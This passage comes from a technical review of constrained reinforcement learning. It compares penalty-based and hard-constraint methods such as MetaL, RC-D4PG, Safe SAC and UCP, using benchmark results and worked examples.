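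They tested four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. They varied the limit and the difficulty of meeting it, so that some settings had no solution, and trained each method with eight seeds. Their "hard" baseline was RC-D4PG, which learns a multiplier meant to bring the final policy within the limit. The table shows averages over all settings. The highest possible return is 1,000, and overshoot is the average amount above the limit.

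| Method | Return | Overshoot | Return minus 1,000 × overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| RC-D4PG | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| Fixed weight 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| Fixed weight 10 | 385 | 0.18 | 209 |
| Fixed weight 100 | 315 | 0.20 | 119 |

MetaL kept nearly all the unconstrained return and halved the overshoot. The researchers chose the factor of 1,000 in the combined score, but RC-D4PG would overtake MetaL only with a factor above about 3,700. The two performed about equally well where the limit was attainable, so the advantage of the soft treatment came from settings where the limit was unattainable. A fixed weight of 0.1 did almost as well on average but failed completely on the humanoid in one setting with an attainable limit.

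Raising the fixed penalty weight from 1 to 100 cut the return by more than half without reducing violations. It is unclear from the averages whether the heavily penalised policies were stuck in poor local optima of the penalised objective or whether large penalties made the value network inaccurate.

### Penalties on accumulated cost

Since 2020, researchers have moved towards penalties that depend on how much cost an episode has already incurred. For example, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) adds the accumulated cost to the policy's input, much as other methods add their multipliers. The penalty is zero for an episode that stays within the limit. For one that exceeds it, the penalty is $\lambda$ times the episode's whole cost or, in a variant linked to CVaR, $\lambda$ times the excess. In the ten episodes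 from the start of this section, with a limit of 25, a Lagrangian method would lower its multiplier to zero because the average cost is only 5. The new method would penalise the bad episode by $50\lambda$, or $25\lambda$ in the variant.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough $\lambda$ ensures that every optimal policy satisfies the average-cost constraint. Their bound on $\lambda$ goes to infinity as the highest cost of any permitted behaviour approaches the cost limit, so it gives no usable value when the limit is zero. Like the exact penalty theorem, this result covers only optimal policies, so it doesn't guarantee that a policy found by local search will satisfy the constraint.

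An example of the method uses three routes and a cost limit of 4. Two routes earn 8 at a cost of 5, and a safe route earns 3 at a cost of 3. The agent must take each route with a probability of at least 0.1. A Lagrangian penalty needs a weight above 2.5 to make the agent prefer the safe route, while the new penalty needs a weight above only 1. Agents trained with either penalty then earn 4, compared with 3 for a hard method that forbids the costly routes. This advantage comes entirely from the minimum probabilities, which do not apply to the hard method. Without them, the penalised agents would also always take the safe route and earn 3. If the limit applies to average cost, the best policy takes a costly route half the time and earns 5.5, but neither penalty produces it.

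Safe DQN, one of the two algorithms, starts with a high weight and lowers it by 5 per cent whenever recent episodes have all stayed within the limit. In the earlier example of the motor that shakes at speeds between 1 and 2, this schedule would hold the search at 1 until the weight fell below 1/4. The search would then cross the unsafe region, run past 3 and stay at 4, because Safe DQN never raises the weight. Keeping the weight above 1/4 would prevent this but leave the search at 1.

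The other algorithm, Safe SAC, combines the penalty with a constraint. It considers only actions whose predicted future cost, added to the cost so far, stays within the limit. On PointGoal and CarGoal, with a limit of 15 and five runs per method, Safe SAC earned the most reward among the methods that met the limit. CPO earned about as much but exceeded the limit, and two projection methods met the limit but earned less. On a simulated motorway merge with a CVaR constraint, Safe SAC did slightly better than WCSAC on both reward and cost. Since Safe SAC uses both a penalty and a constraint on actions, these results do not show that soft penalties work better than hard constraints.

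### Constraining the excess

In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) write that several groups, including Jiang and colleagues, made average-cost constraints stricter without stating the risk-sensitive constraint as a separate problem. Their method, UCP, states this constraint directly by requiring the expected excess over a budget $b$, $\mathbb{E}[\max\{0,Z-b\}]$, to be zero. UCP learns a multiplier for the constraint instead of using a preset weight. Because the excess is never negative, the multiplier could never fall if the target were exactly zero, as with a cost limit of zero. UCP therefore tolerates a small positive excess and lowers the multiplier whenever the excess is below that tolerance.

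The policy also receives the remaining budget as an input, and training starts each episode with a random budget between 0 and 30. A designer who does not know which limit is attainable can then try several without retraining. This uncertainty about limits was the problem that motivated Calian and colleagues. On Safety Gymnasium, with the usual limit of 25 on average cost, UCP beat every baseline on all 16 navigation tasks and matched or beat them on six speed-limit tasks. The baselines included Lagrangian methods and methods that end an episode once it exceeds its budget.

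The choice of constraint does not explain all of this lead. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained versions of their agent with parts removed. These are the results on CarGoal with a budget of 25:

| Constraint | Training budgets | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess (UCP) | Random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |
| Excess | Fixed | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Average cost | Random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
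| Average cost | Fixed | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Average cost, remaining budget hidden | Fixed | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |

The simplest version, in the last row, is an ordinary Lagrangian method built on the same networks. It earned more than UCP and met the limit on average cost, so it did better on this task by the benchmark's rule. The constraint on excess cut the share of episodes over budget from 29 per cent to 9, or to less than 1 with a fixed budget. Random budgets raised the return from 30.1 to 33.3, which Moghimi and Ávila Pires attribute to better exploration. But random budgets also raised the expected excess about tenfold, to 0.6, so the return may have risen simply because the agent satisfied the constraint less strictly.

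A variant with separate budgets for entering hazards, touching vases and moving them shows needless caution more clearly. On the more cluttered level of CarGoal, with all three budgets at zero, the robot earned a return of −0.3 at a total cost of 4.3. With a looser setting, the same trained network earned 5.2 at a total cost of 2.8, and its average cost was lower in all three categories. The cost estimates overlap but the return estimates do not, so the robot gave up reward without becoming measurably safer. Missing data is an unlikely explanation, because one network learned both behaviours from the same training runs. The multiplier or the network's predictions may be least accurate at zero, which is at the edge of the range of training budgets.
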